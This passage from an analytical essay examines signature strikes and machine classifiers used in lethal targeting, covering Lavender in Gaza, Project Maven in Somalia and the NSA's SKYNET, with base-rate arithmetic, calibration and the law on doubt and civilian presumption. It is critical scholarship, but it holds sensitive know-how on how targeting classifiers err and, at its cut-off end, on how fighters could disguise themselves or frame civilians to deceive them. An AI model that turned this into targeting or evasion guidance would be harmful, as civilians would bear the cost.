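| Transporting weapons | Yes | Being armed is not enough, since nearly all men in Yemen are |
| Being in a known al-Qaeda compound | Yes | A mainly civilian compound is a target only while it has a military use |
| Military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity | Never | Sex, age and place |
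| Consorting with known militants | Never | Acquaintance |
| Armed men in trucks in an area under al-Qaeda control | Never | A common possession, a common vehicle and a place |
| "Facilitating" terrorist activity | Depends on the act | Guiding an armed group or supplying ammunition during hostilities is enough; recruitment, propaganda, finance, food and lodging are not |

Heller approves of strikes on weapons transporters, but that pattern covers both a driver supplying a firing position and a smuggler bound for a depot, whom the ICRC still regards as a civilian. Even the best signature on the list therefore requires a fact about the destination that the load does not reveal. The truck signature on ProPublica's list, "groups of armed militants traveling by truck toward the war in Afghanistan", has the same problem. The passengers are lawful targets if they really are fighters on their way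 to an attack, but describing them as "militants" traveling "toward the war" already assumes most of that conclusion.

The demand for evidence is probably the greater obstacle. Heller says that to confirm that someone belongs to an armed group, analysts have to follow him over time and use intercepted communications and informants. Signature strikes mostly killed low-ranking and mid-ranking men, and an agency is unlikely to spend such resources on them. The strikes also took place in parts of Pakistan and Yemen where Heller thought intercepts and informants were scarce. Officials disagreed, telling reporters that strikes followed days of surveillance. One said in 2010 that the CIA chose people "whose actions over time have made it obvious that they are a threat". The government kept its criteria and evidence secret, so outsiders could not check who was right in any given case.

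In his memorandum for the 2013 collection, Melzer objected to officials' use of categories such as suspected "terrorists", "militants" and "jihadists", which IHL does not define and which have no bearing on whether someone may be attacked. He also thought that drone operators should be held to a higher standard of care. A drone can follow a person for days or weeks, so its operators can rarely claim that they had to decide as quickly as an infantryman under fire.

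All this assumes that an armed conflict exists where the strike takes place. If it does not, human rights law applies, which allows far less killing. Heller concludes that most of the signature strikes that IHL permits would be unlawful under human rights law. The issue has returned with American attacks on alleged drug smugglers. *Three Hops To Your Doom*, published in the newsletter Forever Wars, cites a lawmaker's account of a Pentagon briefer saying that the military did not need to know the identities of the people it was attacking, and likens this to the rules for signature strikes. The comparison is fair in that neither requires knowing who the targets are, but whether smugglers are parties to any armed conflict is a separate and more basic question.

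### The case for signature strikes

The Obama administration never publicly defended signature strikes as such. When asked about them in April 2012, John Brennan, Obama's counter-terrorism adviser, said he had been speaking only about strikes on specific individuals. He added that everything the government did against al-Qaeda was consistent with the rule of law (reproduced in emptywheel, 2013). Anonymous officials argued that a group may depend on people nobody has heard of, and that the strikes worked.

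Al-Wuhayshi's death is some evidence for that, and so is the claim about wanted terrorists. If groups of men at a training camp often include a leader, attacking such groups will sometimes kill leaders whom the CIA could not otherwise find. But we can learn little from this about the other people in the groups, because a pattern that finds senior militants well could also fit many farmers, policemen and wedding guests.

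Philip Mudd, a former CIA counter-terrorism official quoted in the CNAS commentary, argued instead that unpredictable strikes left armed groups so afraid of informers that they tore themselves apart looking for them. The commentary points out that militants in the Pakistani border region executed alleged informants at "alarming rates", and that many of the people at risk were civilians. But it warns that ground raids have also killed civilians because of poor intelligence, and that a programme to capture militants in territory they control would probably turn into one that killed them. That is a reason to compare signature strikes with what would replace them, but it does not help to justify a strike on people whose behaviour did not legally make them targets, because IHL does not let an army set aside one civilian's immunity to reduce harm overall.

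### How behaviour turns back into identity

Heller's three forbidden signatures show how easily a behavioural test can stop testing conduct. One of them, "military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity", describes no act. Asked how the government defined a target, Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, said that "the definition is a male between the ages of 20 and 40". He was complaining rather than quoting a rule, and other officials described more demanding criteria, but he had been in a position to know how the criteria worked.

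The slide can also happen when the rule does mention an act. Where nearly all men carry rifles, "armed men in an area under al-Qaeda control" covers nearly the same people as "men in an area under al-Qaeda control". One can test a rule by deleting its references to sex, age, place and acquaintances and seeing whether the remainder would justify an attack on anyone. "Assembling a car bomb", another signature on ProPublica's list, passes this test fairly well, but "travelling by truck with a rifle" fails it.

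A similar change can happen in the minds of the people watching. In the hours before the Uruzgan attack, the Predator crew at first called the people in the vehicles "individuals", "passengers" and "guys". After the pilot and the sensor operator thought they saw one man with a rifle, they routinely called them "MAMs", for military-age males, according to Geographical Imaginations. They changed how they described the whole group, including men who held nothing, because of one possible weapon.

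Acquaintance can also mislead because people meet their enemies as well as their friends. On 29 August 2012, drones killed five men in a palm grove behind a mosque in Khashamir, in south-east Yemen. Yemen's Defence Ministry described three of them as al-Qaeda members who had been "meeting their fellows". Human Rights Watch (2013) found that the other two were Salim bin Ali Jaber, a cleric who had long preached against al-Qaeda's violence, and his cousin Walid, one of the village's few policemen. Relatives said that the three suspects had demanded the meeting because of a sermon the cleric had given against their group, and that Walid had come along for security. Human Rights Watch treats the strike as a targeted killing, and the attackers may have been after the three suspects. But under a rule against "consorting with known militants", the meeting would have counted against the cleric, even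 though he was there because he opposed them.

In 2012 the New York Times reported that the administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence gathered after their deaths proved them innocent. Officials defended this as simple logic, saying that people near a senior al-Qaeda figure or in an area of known terrorist activity were probably up to no good. Heller's Opinio Juris post *Signature Strikes* (2012) compares the report with the words of William Calley, the American lieutenant whose orders led to the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because counting the dead as combatants is different from ordering people killed. But Melzer describes the same presumption as applying to men in the area of a *planned* attack. Used that way, it would lower the estimate of civilian deaths a commander must weigh before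 firing, and so make more attacks look permissible.

### Lavender

The best-known software for classifying people as fighters is Lavender, which Israel is reported to have used in Gaza after October 2023. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, citing six anonymous intelligence officers. They said it gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It used data on known members to find others who resembled them. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, recommends such a system in a book that doesn't name Lavender. The book's examples of incriminating features include changing phones every few months, moving house often and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

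People in a bombarded territory have ordinary reasons to change phones and addresses, and people in the same WhatsApp group may simply know each other. None of these three behaviours is an act of fighting. They may still be statistically useful if members of an armed group show them much more often than other people do, but they can only identify someone as needing investigation.

According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war. The army authorised wide use of its lists about two weeks in, after staff checked several hundred results by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. If that error rate held across the whole list, roughly 3,700 of the people marked had little or no connection with an armed group. The officers said those wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people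 with the same name as a militant and people who had acquired a militant's old phone.

The 90 per cent figure is less reassuring than it looks because the check reportedly concerned affiliation with Hamas, whereas the ICRC's test is whether someone has a continuous combat function. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The armed wings had no women, so a woman on the list had to be an error. Confirming the target's sex would have caught some mistakes, but it could not distinguish a fighter from a male civilian.

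The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system that identified terrorist operatives or tried to predict whether a person was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. That denial is hard to reconcile with a public lecture in 2023, before the war, in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool for finding dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. He also said that intelligence officers made the final decision. The two sides may partly be describing different things, since a database can hold a score, and busy officers can ignore a rule requiring independent examination.

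Later reporting has established more about Israel's targeting policy than about Lavender itself. In December 2024 the New York Times, drawing on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that Israel had loosened its rules on 7 October 2023 to let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May of that year, when the death toll in Gaza was about 53,000. The army disputed the figures. Even if the figures are right, they don't show how accurate Lavender was, because the dead include bystanders, fighters the database did not name and people selected by other methods. The officers are still the only source for the 10 per cent error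 rate.

### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven, whose software spotted the van at Barisha, does a more limited job. It was built to detect objects, combine data from many sensors, and help track targets and analyse their patterns of life. Developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, writes that the military introduced the software there in December 2017, at an airbase that housed American special forces. The programme's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

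In November 2026 The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from military action, jointly published an analysis of what followed Maven's arrival. In The Intercept's article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, which cover alleged American strikes in the two years before and the two years after Maven's arrival.

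| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to more strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike. The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from about nine of 64 (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five), could easily be chance because the numbers are so small.

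Targeting policy changed at nearly the same time. In March 2017 Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let lower-ranking officers approve attacks and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike, even without software. It is also hard to correct the comparison for them, because about nine months of the "before" period fall after the designation.

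Shabibi acknowledges these other factors and says that secrecy about which strikes used AI makes its role in civilian harm nearly impossible to establish. The figures are evidence against the simple claim that introducing AI makes a campaign visibly safer for civilians. They cannot establish that Maven caused the deaths or rule out that more civilians would have died without it. Strikes would be expected to rise if Maven did its job, since part of its purpose was to find more targets faster, but looser rules would also be expected to increase them. Palantir, the company behind Maven's main software platform, responded that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the coverage reports no figures from the company.

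According to Manson's book, the first generation of Maven's models detected objects correctly less than 30 per cent of the time in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, where the models had trained on local footage. They also measure how well the models could tell whether a shape was a vehicle or a person, which is much easier than telling whether a person is a fighter.

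To do better, a researcher would need to know which strikes used the software, what it contributed to each and who died. There may be no record of which strikes used it. When Airwars and The Independent asked about one strike that had killed a civilian, the US military said it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had been involved, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

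### Why the results are hard to score

When attackers target a named man, somebody can later check whether he was there. In a signature strike, the attackers predict only that the people they kill will turn out to be fighters of some kind. If the attackers never knew who those people were, finding out requires an investigation on the ground, often in territory that the enemy controls.

An army that counts the men it kills as fighters unless evidence shows otherwise loses most of its reason to investigate. Suppose a series of strikes kills 100 men, 30 of them civilians, and the army receives evidence of innocence in only three cases. The official error rate is then 3 per cent, but the true rate is 30 per cent. Fewer investigations make the targeting pattern look more accurate. Software trained on these records would learn from 27 civilians labelled as fighters, and it would score well when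 tested against the same labels.

Public casualty totals for Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia differed widely. In his foreword to the 2013 collection, Nehal Bhuta put the number of people killed since 2001 at more than 3,000. Official accounts included almost no civilians, while one outside estimate put the number of civilians closer to 900. The CIA appeared convinced that its strikes had caused no incidental civilian harm since May 2010. Melzer thought this more likely to reflect flawed criteria than the facts.

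Single strikes could be just as contested. In March 2011 drones attacked a gathering at Datta Khel in Pakistan. American officials said the strike killed about 20 militants. They said the group was heavily armed, that some of its members had links to al-Qaeda and that all had "acted in a manner consistent with" militants connected to it. Villagers said the gathering was a jirga, a traditional assembly, held to discuss a dispute about a mine. The Associated Press later found that 38 civilians and tribal policemen had died. Elders at a jirga arrive in groups, some of them armed, and sit together for hours, so they can match the signature of a militant gathering.

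Somalia shows how an army that mostly reviews itself can fail to acknowledge civilian deaths. For years US Africa Command issued almost identical statements after its strikes, quoted in The Nation, saying it assessed that no civilians had been injured or killed. It said this after attacking a vehicle near the town of El Buur on 1 April 2018, announcing that it had killed five "terrorists". A year later it admitted that two of the five were a woman and a child. Its spokesman told The Intercept (2019) that this was its first confirmed case of civilian casualties in Somalia. By then Airwars had documented at least 25 civilian deaths from the two years before December 2017 alone. The Pulitzer Center (2023) reports that a Pentagon inquiry into the El Buur strike concluded that the forces involved had followed standard procedures. If so, forces could follow the procedures and still kill civilians,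 which should have been more worrying than a breach.

Targeting errors have become harder to count since Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). A Guardian investigation found that an American drone strike on the farming town of Jamaame that November killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. Witnesses saw no al-Shabaab fighters there, according to *Somali Civilian Deaths Intensify Scrutiny of US Operations*, which summarises the investigation. The military acknowledged strikes in the area but not the civilian deaths.

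Officials do sometimes admit killing civilians. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report, required by Congress, that accepted this death toll for two US strikes in Yemen in 2025. One strike hit a port, where many people died and outsiders had documented the deaths. When a man carrying a rifle like his neighbours' is killed alone on a rural road, there is much less evidence for disputing the official account.

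Outside monitors depend on relatives, local media and social media posts, and they may miss deaths where an armed group controls communications. They may also count a fighter as a civilian if his family conceals what he did. Airwars publishes minimum figures partly for these reasons. But most signature strikes have left less information than a monitor's record, which gives a name, a place and a date that others can check even if the monitor got the case wrong.

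## How often will a behaviour classifier be wrong, and how much doubt does the law allow?

Armies rarely find out how many of the strangers they killed were civilians, but anyone who knows a classifier's error rates can estimate how many mistakes to expect from it. The estimate depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the share of people under surveillance who are fighters. That share is usually small, so even a good classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

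### The base-rate problem

Suppose software monitors 100,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters. It flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others (its false positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Civilians | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged people are fighters, or about 8 per cent. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

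P(fighter | flagged) = (0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.083

The left-hand side is the probability that someone the software has flagged is a fighter. On the right, 0.9 × 0.001 is the chance that a person picked at random is a fighter whom the software flags, and 0.01 × 0.999 is the chance that he is a civilian whom it wrongly flags. Civilians outnumber fighters by 999 to one, so the 1 per cent of civilians who are flagged are eleven times as many people as the 90 per cent of fighters who are.

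A flag is real evidence. It raises the probability that someone is a fighter from one in 1,000 to about one in 12, which is a good reason to look at him more closely. The danger is that a user hears "catches 90 per cent of fighters" and takes it to mean that 90 per cent of flagged people are fighters. Overall accuracy is even less informative. This software is right about 98,991 people, so its maker could truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy, but a program that called everybody a civilian would score 99.9 per cent. (The 90 per cent reported for Israel's Lavender is a different kind of figure. It was the share of checked results that staff judged correct, so it already reflects the base rate.)

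If half the people in a place were fighters, about 99 per cent of those the same software flagged would be fighters. A success rate measured around enemy trenches is therefore a poor guide to how the software will perform over a town. The base rate, meaning the share of people who are fighters, is also usually a guess, because nobody has an exact count of the insurgents.

Better software would help, but for nine in ten flagged people in the example to be fighters, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, or ten civilians out of 99,900. A developer would need a large trial to show that its software had achieved this. Even if the software made no mistakes on 30,000 civilians, the testers could be only about 95 per cent confident that its false positive rate was below 0.01 per cent, and only for civilians like the ones in the trial.

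### When does a second test help?

Suppose everyone the software flags goes through a second test that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the software's. It confirms 81 of the 90 fighters and wrongly confirms about 10 of the 999 civilians, so about 89 per cent of the people it confirms are fighters. But the two tests together miss 19 of the 100 fighters, while the software alone missed 10.

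If the second test repeats all of the software's errors, it confirms the same 1,089 people, and the share who are fighters stays at 8 per cent. Most real checks repeat some of the errors. A test that confirmed 81 of the fighters but also half of the wrongly flagged civilians would raise the share only to 14 per cent.

Independent checks are hard to get because the features that mislead one observer tend to mislead the next. A farmer digging at night looks suspicious to the software and to the analyst who reviews the video, for the same reason. Two programs trained on the same examples are likely to share mistakes. Before the Uruzgan attack, doubling the number of screeners did not help because they all watched the same narrow picture. A neighbour who knows that the farmer's field floods has a different kind of evidence, and an analyst may learn more from one conversation with that neighbour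 than from several more hours of video.

### SKYNET

Some of the most detailed public figures for a real behaviour classifier come from SKYNET, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to look for al-Qaeda couriers among Pakistan's phone users. The figures appear in leaked NSA slides titled *SKYNET Courier Detection via Machine Learning*. Another copy, which The Intercept published as *SKYNET* (2015), is dated 5 June 2012.

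The NSA had seven phones that it attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. It wanted to find others that "behave similarly" among about 55 million phones that it had seen in Pakistan and that had stayed within Pakistan and Afghanistan. Its method used records of calls and movements, summarised in 80 features, and did not trace who had called the known couriers. To test the method, its analysts trained a program on six of the seven phones and on 100,000 randomly chosen phones, whose owners they assumed were innocent, and checked whether the program could find the seventh.

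The analysts first ranked phones by their similarity to the average courier. They then tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. For each method, they reported the false alarm rate at a setting that missed half of the couriers. The last column shows how many false alarms that rate would produce across all 55 million phones.

| Method | False alarm rate | False alarms among 55 million phones |
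|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra training examples | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Couriers are so rare that even a false alarm rate of 0.008 per cent can produce more false alarms than correct identifications. Nobody has published how many couriers there were. If there were 1,000, the best version would have found 500 of them along with 4,400 other people, so about 10 per cent of those flagged would have been couriers. For the version with a 0.18 per cent false alarm rate, the figure would have been 0.5 per cent.

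Patrick Ball, the research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the work "bad science". According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, he objected that there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that the results would be worthless if the agency had tested the model on the records it used for training. According to the slides, the analysts hid each courier's phone before looking for it, which partly addresses his second objection. The small number is a bigger problem, because a program that finds four of seven couriers could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 18 to 90 per cent. The seven may also have resembled one another more than they resembled other couriers, especially if they served the same few leaders.

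The highest-scoring phone among those carried to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The NSA had listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A reporter who interviews militants has to travel to meet them and has reasons to be careful with phones, so his phone records may well resemble a courier's.

A different result encouraged the analysts. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning the NSA had chosen them for surveillance, while a random selection would have contained fewer than one. Finding such phones far more often than chance would is useful in a tool for deciding whom to investigate, but earlier surveillance is evidence of suspicion and does not show that the owners were couriers. The result also leaves the other 479 phones unexplained.

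There is no public proof that a SKYNET score alone ever led to a strike. Popular Science says nobody outside the government knows what the NSA did with the results. It reports that American drones have killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004, far fewer than the 99,000 false alarms, so the government was evidently not attacking everyone the program could flag. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it much more likely that analysts used such scores as one source among several. That would make SKYNET less alarming, but it leaves open how much weight a score received and whether the other sources were independent of it.

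The Just Security article also raises the concern that call records replace evidence of what a person did with evidence of who or what he resembles. Even a man correctly identified as an al-Qaeda courier may not be taking part in a particular military operation, so the legal question would remain open. The article adds that IHL should let civilians work out which actions put them in danger. A person can decide to stay away from an ambush, but he can hardly know that his travel and phone habits make him look like a courier.

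### Labels, places and scores

The arithmetic so far depends on three assumptions, any of which could be wrong: that testers know who the fighters are, that civilians behave the same way everywhere, and that a score means what it appears to mean.

SKYNET's developers wanted more than seven examples, so they collected phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" and the code of an NSA office. They kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. A phone could therefore be labelled a courier's in the training data because it appeared in such a report and its owner travelled a lot. Adding these examples cut the measured false alarm rate from 0.18 to 0.008 per cent. Some of that gain may be circular, because the developers chose the examples partly by their travel patterns and then trained the program to recognise travel patterns. The program also became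 slightly worse at ranking the couriers it was meant to find near the top of its list.

A program trained on analysts' suspicions learns to predict whom analysts will suspect. Testing it against the same kind of labels hides its mistakes, just as strike records hide mistakes when they count dead civilians as fighters. A better test would use people whose roles investigators had established in some other way, for instance from an armed group's captured records. By comparison, assuming that 100,000 random phone users were innocent probably introduced little error, because a sample of that size would contain only about two couriers if there were 1,000 among 55 million phones.

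Error rates also change with the place and the people observed. SKYNET's early detector did much worse when the NSA compared couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region, which were the phones it intended to search. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a similar problem over time, known as drift. As a war goes on, uniforms, legal definitions and the surroundings change, and the training data stop matching the conditions in which the system operates. Civilians also change their habits. If power cuts or air raids lead farmers to work at night, a classifier that treats night-time digging as suspicious might wrongly flag 5 per cent of civilians instead of 1 per cent, even though its software is the same. In the example of 100,000 people, fewer than 2 per cent of those flagged would then be fighters.

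Tests of activity recognition from aerial video do not remove this uncertainty. UAV-Human, a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2021, includes drone footage of people performing 155 kinds of activity. A high score would show that software can tell those activities apart, but would not give the false positive rate for civilians in a war zone, where the activities occur at different frequencies and the observer also needs to know their purpose. A test for targeting would have to include long stretches of footage of ordinary life in the region concerned and report how many innocent people the software flagged per day.

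A subtler mistake is to read a classifier's score as a probability. A score is calibrated if it matches the real frequency, so that 90 per cent of people who score 90 are fighters. Many classifiers' scores don't have this meaning because they only rank people by how closely they resemble fighters. Guo and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that neural networks of the time tended to be overconfident, though a simple correction worked well on data similar to the test data.

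A classifier calibrated on one population can be wrong about another. Suppose developers calibrate it on a group in which half the people are fighters. In that group, a score of 90 means a 90 per cent chance of being a fighter, so the evidence behind the score is nine times as likely to come from a fighter as from a civilian. In a town where one person in 1,000 is a fighter, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, so someone who scores 90 has less than a 1 per cent chance of being a fighter. An officer who sees only the score cannot tell that its meaning has changed.

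### Feasible precautions

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to reduce doubt by doing everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful. The ICRC applies this duty both to whether a person is a civilian and, if so, to whether he is directly participating in hostilities. Several treaties on particular weapons define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations.

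Checking again with the same sensor may satisfy a procedure but barely change the probability that the person is a fighter. A different source, such as a ground patrol or a call to someone who knows the building, can change it a great deal. If such a source is available and there is time to use it, a commander who only looks at the same video again has a weak claim to have done everything feasible.

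Earlier spending also affects which checks are feasible. Just Security argues that governments devote far more resources to finding targets than to identifying civilians, and that this can make checks seem slow, expensive or unlikely to help when a commander has to decide. A lack of local informants may really limit the commander on the night of an attack, even though the army could have recruited some a year earlier. Lawyers who look only at the commander's options that night will miss the effect of those earlier decisions.

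### The presumption of civilian protection

Some doubt remains after every check. Under article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a person whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". The ICRC applies the same presumption when there is doubt about whether a civilian's conduct amounts to direct participation in hostilities or whether someone has joined an armed group. The presumption still allows force in law enforcement or self-defence.

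The ICRC's Guidance requires attackers to be as certain as they can reasonably be in the circumstances, taking into account the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation and the harm that a wrong decision would do to their own forces or to protected people. They do not need the certainty of a criminal trial. This standard is realistic for a soldier under fire, but it is awkward where intelligence is poor and attackers can achieve little certainty. The sensible reading is that when the best achievable evidence is still weak, the doubt remains and the army should not attack. If little certainty were enough, people in remote areas, such as the parts of Pakistan where the CIA had few informants, would have less protection than people in a well-observed city.

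States have interpreted article 50(1) in ways that leave them more room to attack. Britain applies it only to "substantial doubt", and Norway's manual calls for weighing the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at the US Military Academy, collect these examples in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). They also point out that the treaty's drafters replaced "presumed" with "considered", partly to make the rule easier for soldiers to understand. In their view, the rule was meant to stop armies from attacking people without first checking whether they are civilians, and it applies only when the indications about a person are mixed.

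### The American manual before and after 2023

The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, rejected the presumption in the first edition of its *Law of War Manual* in 2015. Its lawyers feared that a presumption would demand unrealistic certainty and encourage fighters to hide among civilians. On 31 July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed its position, and it now describes a "legal duty" to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Voss (2023) compares the two texts in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*.

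| | Before July 2023 | Since July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | "No legal presumption of civilian status exists" | Commanders must presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective |
| Doubtful cases | No rule prevents commanders from acting on the information they have | Commanders must take feasible precautions to verify the target, with examples in a new section |
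| Speculation | Not enough for an attack | Not enough for an attack |
| Belief required | Good faith, based on the available information | An "honest and genuine belief", together with reasonable professional judgement |
| Required degree of certainty | Not specified | Not specified |

Voss thinks the evidence needed for an attack is probably the same under both texts, although starting from the assumption that a person is protected may affect how commanders think about doubt. The new text lists circumstances that affect how certain they must be: the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage. It does not explain how to weigh them.

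Critics disagree about whether this goes too far or not far enough. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), a post on a Duke University website, argues that the presumption could endanger both groups. Nasu and Watts fear that it will make soldiers hesitate. They also think it is broader than the Protocol because the main sentence does not limit it to cases of doubt. Another post in the same series, Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision – What's In a Presumption?*, compares it to telling jurors that a defendant is presumed innocent without explaining what would rebut the presumption. A lawyer who used to advise on targets makes a similar complaint in *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*. Doubt almost always exists, the lawyer writes, and a commander told to presume that someone is a civilian will ask how certain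 he must be that the person is not one.

That complaint seems right. Suppose a man flagged by a classifier has an 8 per cent chance of being a fighter. The flag is "information", and it is more than speculation. But he is eleven times as likely to be a civilian, so it would be absurd to say that the flag "indicates" he is a lawful target, though under the manual commanders have to work that out for themselves.

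The 2023 wording still appears to be in force, but the government has cut much of the staff who helped commanders apply it. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and the team at Central Command from ten to one. The centre has been developing an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an army exercise. The article gives no figure for the assistant's accuracy. The Pentagon also abandoned a planned database of civilian harm, which might have shown how often targeting decisions were wrong. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported in August that the Pentagon might restore part of the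 programme.

### How certain is certain enough?

Decision theory offers a way to derive a threshold. Let p be the probability that a person is a lawful target, B the benefit of attacking him if he is, and C the cost of attacking him if he is not. An attack has a positive expected value if

pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C ÷ (B + C).

If a wrongful attack is as bad as a correct one is good, p must exceed 50 per cent. If it is nine times as bad, so that C = 9B, the threshold is 9B ÷ 10B, or 90 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99 per cent. Two independent tests like those described above, which together give 89 per cent, would fall just short of the 90 per cent threshold. Attacking on a single flag, at 8 per cent, would make sense only if a correct attack did more than eleven times as much good as a wrongful one did harm.

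The benefit B should count only what an attack gains over the best alternative. If soldiers could arrest the man, or watch him for another hour without much risk, attacking him now gains them little even if he is a fighter, so B is small and the threshold rises. A fighter who is about to attack leaves no time for alternatives, so B is larger and the threshold falls.

Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, defends a demanding standard in *Law and Morality at War* (2017). He relies on the widely shared view that killing someone is much worse than failing to prevent a death. A soldier who mistakenly shoots a civilian kills an innocent person, while one who holds his fire at worst allows a fighter to kill somebody later. On this view, C is much larger than B even when there is one life on each side, so a soldier needs far more than a balance of probabilities before shooting. Haque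 also thinks soldiers should accept some risk to themselves to avoid killing civilians by mistake.

In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Schmitt and Michael Schauss argue instead that the law sets no fixed degree of certainty, and that how certain a reasonable attacker must be depends on the circumstances, including the value of the target and the harm a mistake would cause. The formula partly supports them, because B and C differ from one attack to the next. A fixed threshold of 90 per cent would forbid a sentry to fire at a man who was 80 per cent likely to be about to detonate a bomb in a barracks. Voss adds that commanders cannot in practice put numbers on B and C and rely largely on intuition and experience.

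A fully variable standard is weakest when the stakes are high. Suppose a wrongful attack would kill one civilian and a correct one would save 100 people. If all lives count equally, the threshold falls to about 1 per cent, and the army may attack a man who is almost certainly innocent. Soldiers can believe the stakes are at least this high, as the team at Kabul did when it thought thousands of people at the airport were in danger. A defender of Haque's position can reply that an innocent man does not lose his right to life because others fear what someone else might do.

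A reasonable compromise would let the required certainty vary but set a minimum. An army that deliberately attacks a person who is more likely than not to be a civilian can hardly claim to have "considered" him a civilian in case of doubt, so attackers should have to be at least 50 per cent sure that their target is not a civilian. This minimum would rule out attacks based only on flags like those in the example or in SKYNET. It is harder to say how much more certainty the law should require. Haque's argument is most persuasive for planned strikes, where the attackers choose the time and have other options, and Schmitt's for sudden encounters. Signature strikes after days of surveillance resemble planned strikes, so they should have to meet something close to Haque's standard.

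Errors also add up over many attacks. If an army carried out 1,000 strikes on individuals and was 90 per cent certain each time, it should expect about 100 of the dead to be civilians it had aimed at. A minister who approves the whole campaign is therefore accepting a large and fairly predictable number of wrongful deaths, even though the risk of error may look small to an officer approving a single strike.

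A soldier can act on a "reasonable belief" without expressing it as a percentage, but a program that turns scores into flags needs a cut-off, and somebody has to choose it. If developers choose it to keep analysts' workload manageable, they have in effect set a standard of doubt for reasons unrelated to the law. The commander knows how urgent an attack is and what else could be done, so the cut-off needs his approval for each operation. He also needs to know what share of the people above it are likely to be fighters in that place, which he cannot work out from the scores alone.

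## How can observed behaviour be faked?

Fighters have strong reasons to find out what attracts attention and stop doing it, but the calculations above assume that they behave the same way whether or not anyone is trying to classify them.

A fighter can disguise himself as a civilian or escape detection altogether, so that the opposing army misses him. Somebody can also frame a civilian or a friendly soldier by making them look hostile, so that the army attacks the wrong person. Both kinds of deception can work through a person's actions, the signals that a phone or a ship gives off, or weaknesses in the software that interprets the data.

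| What is false | Disguise | Framing |
|---|---|---|
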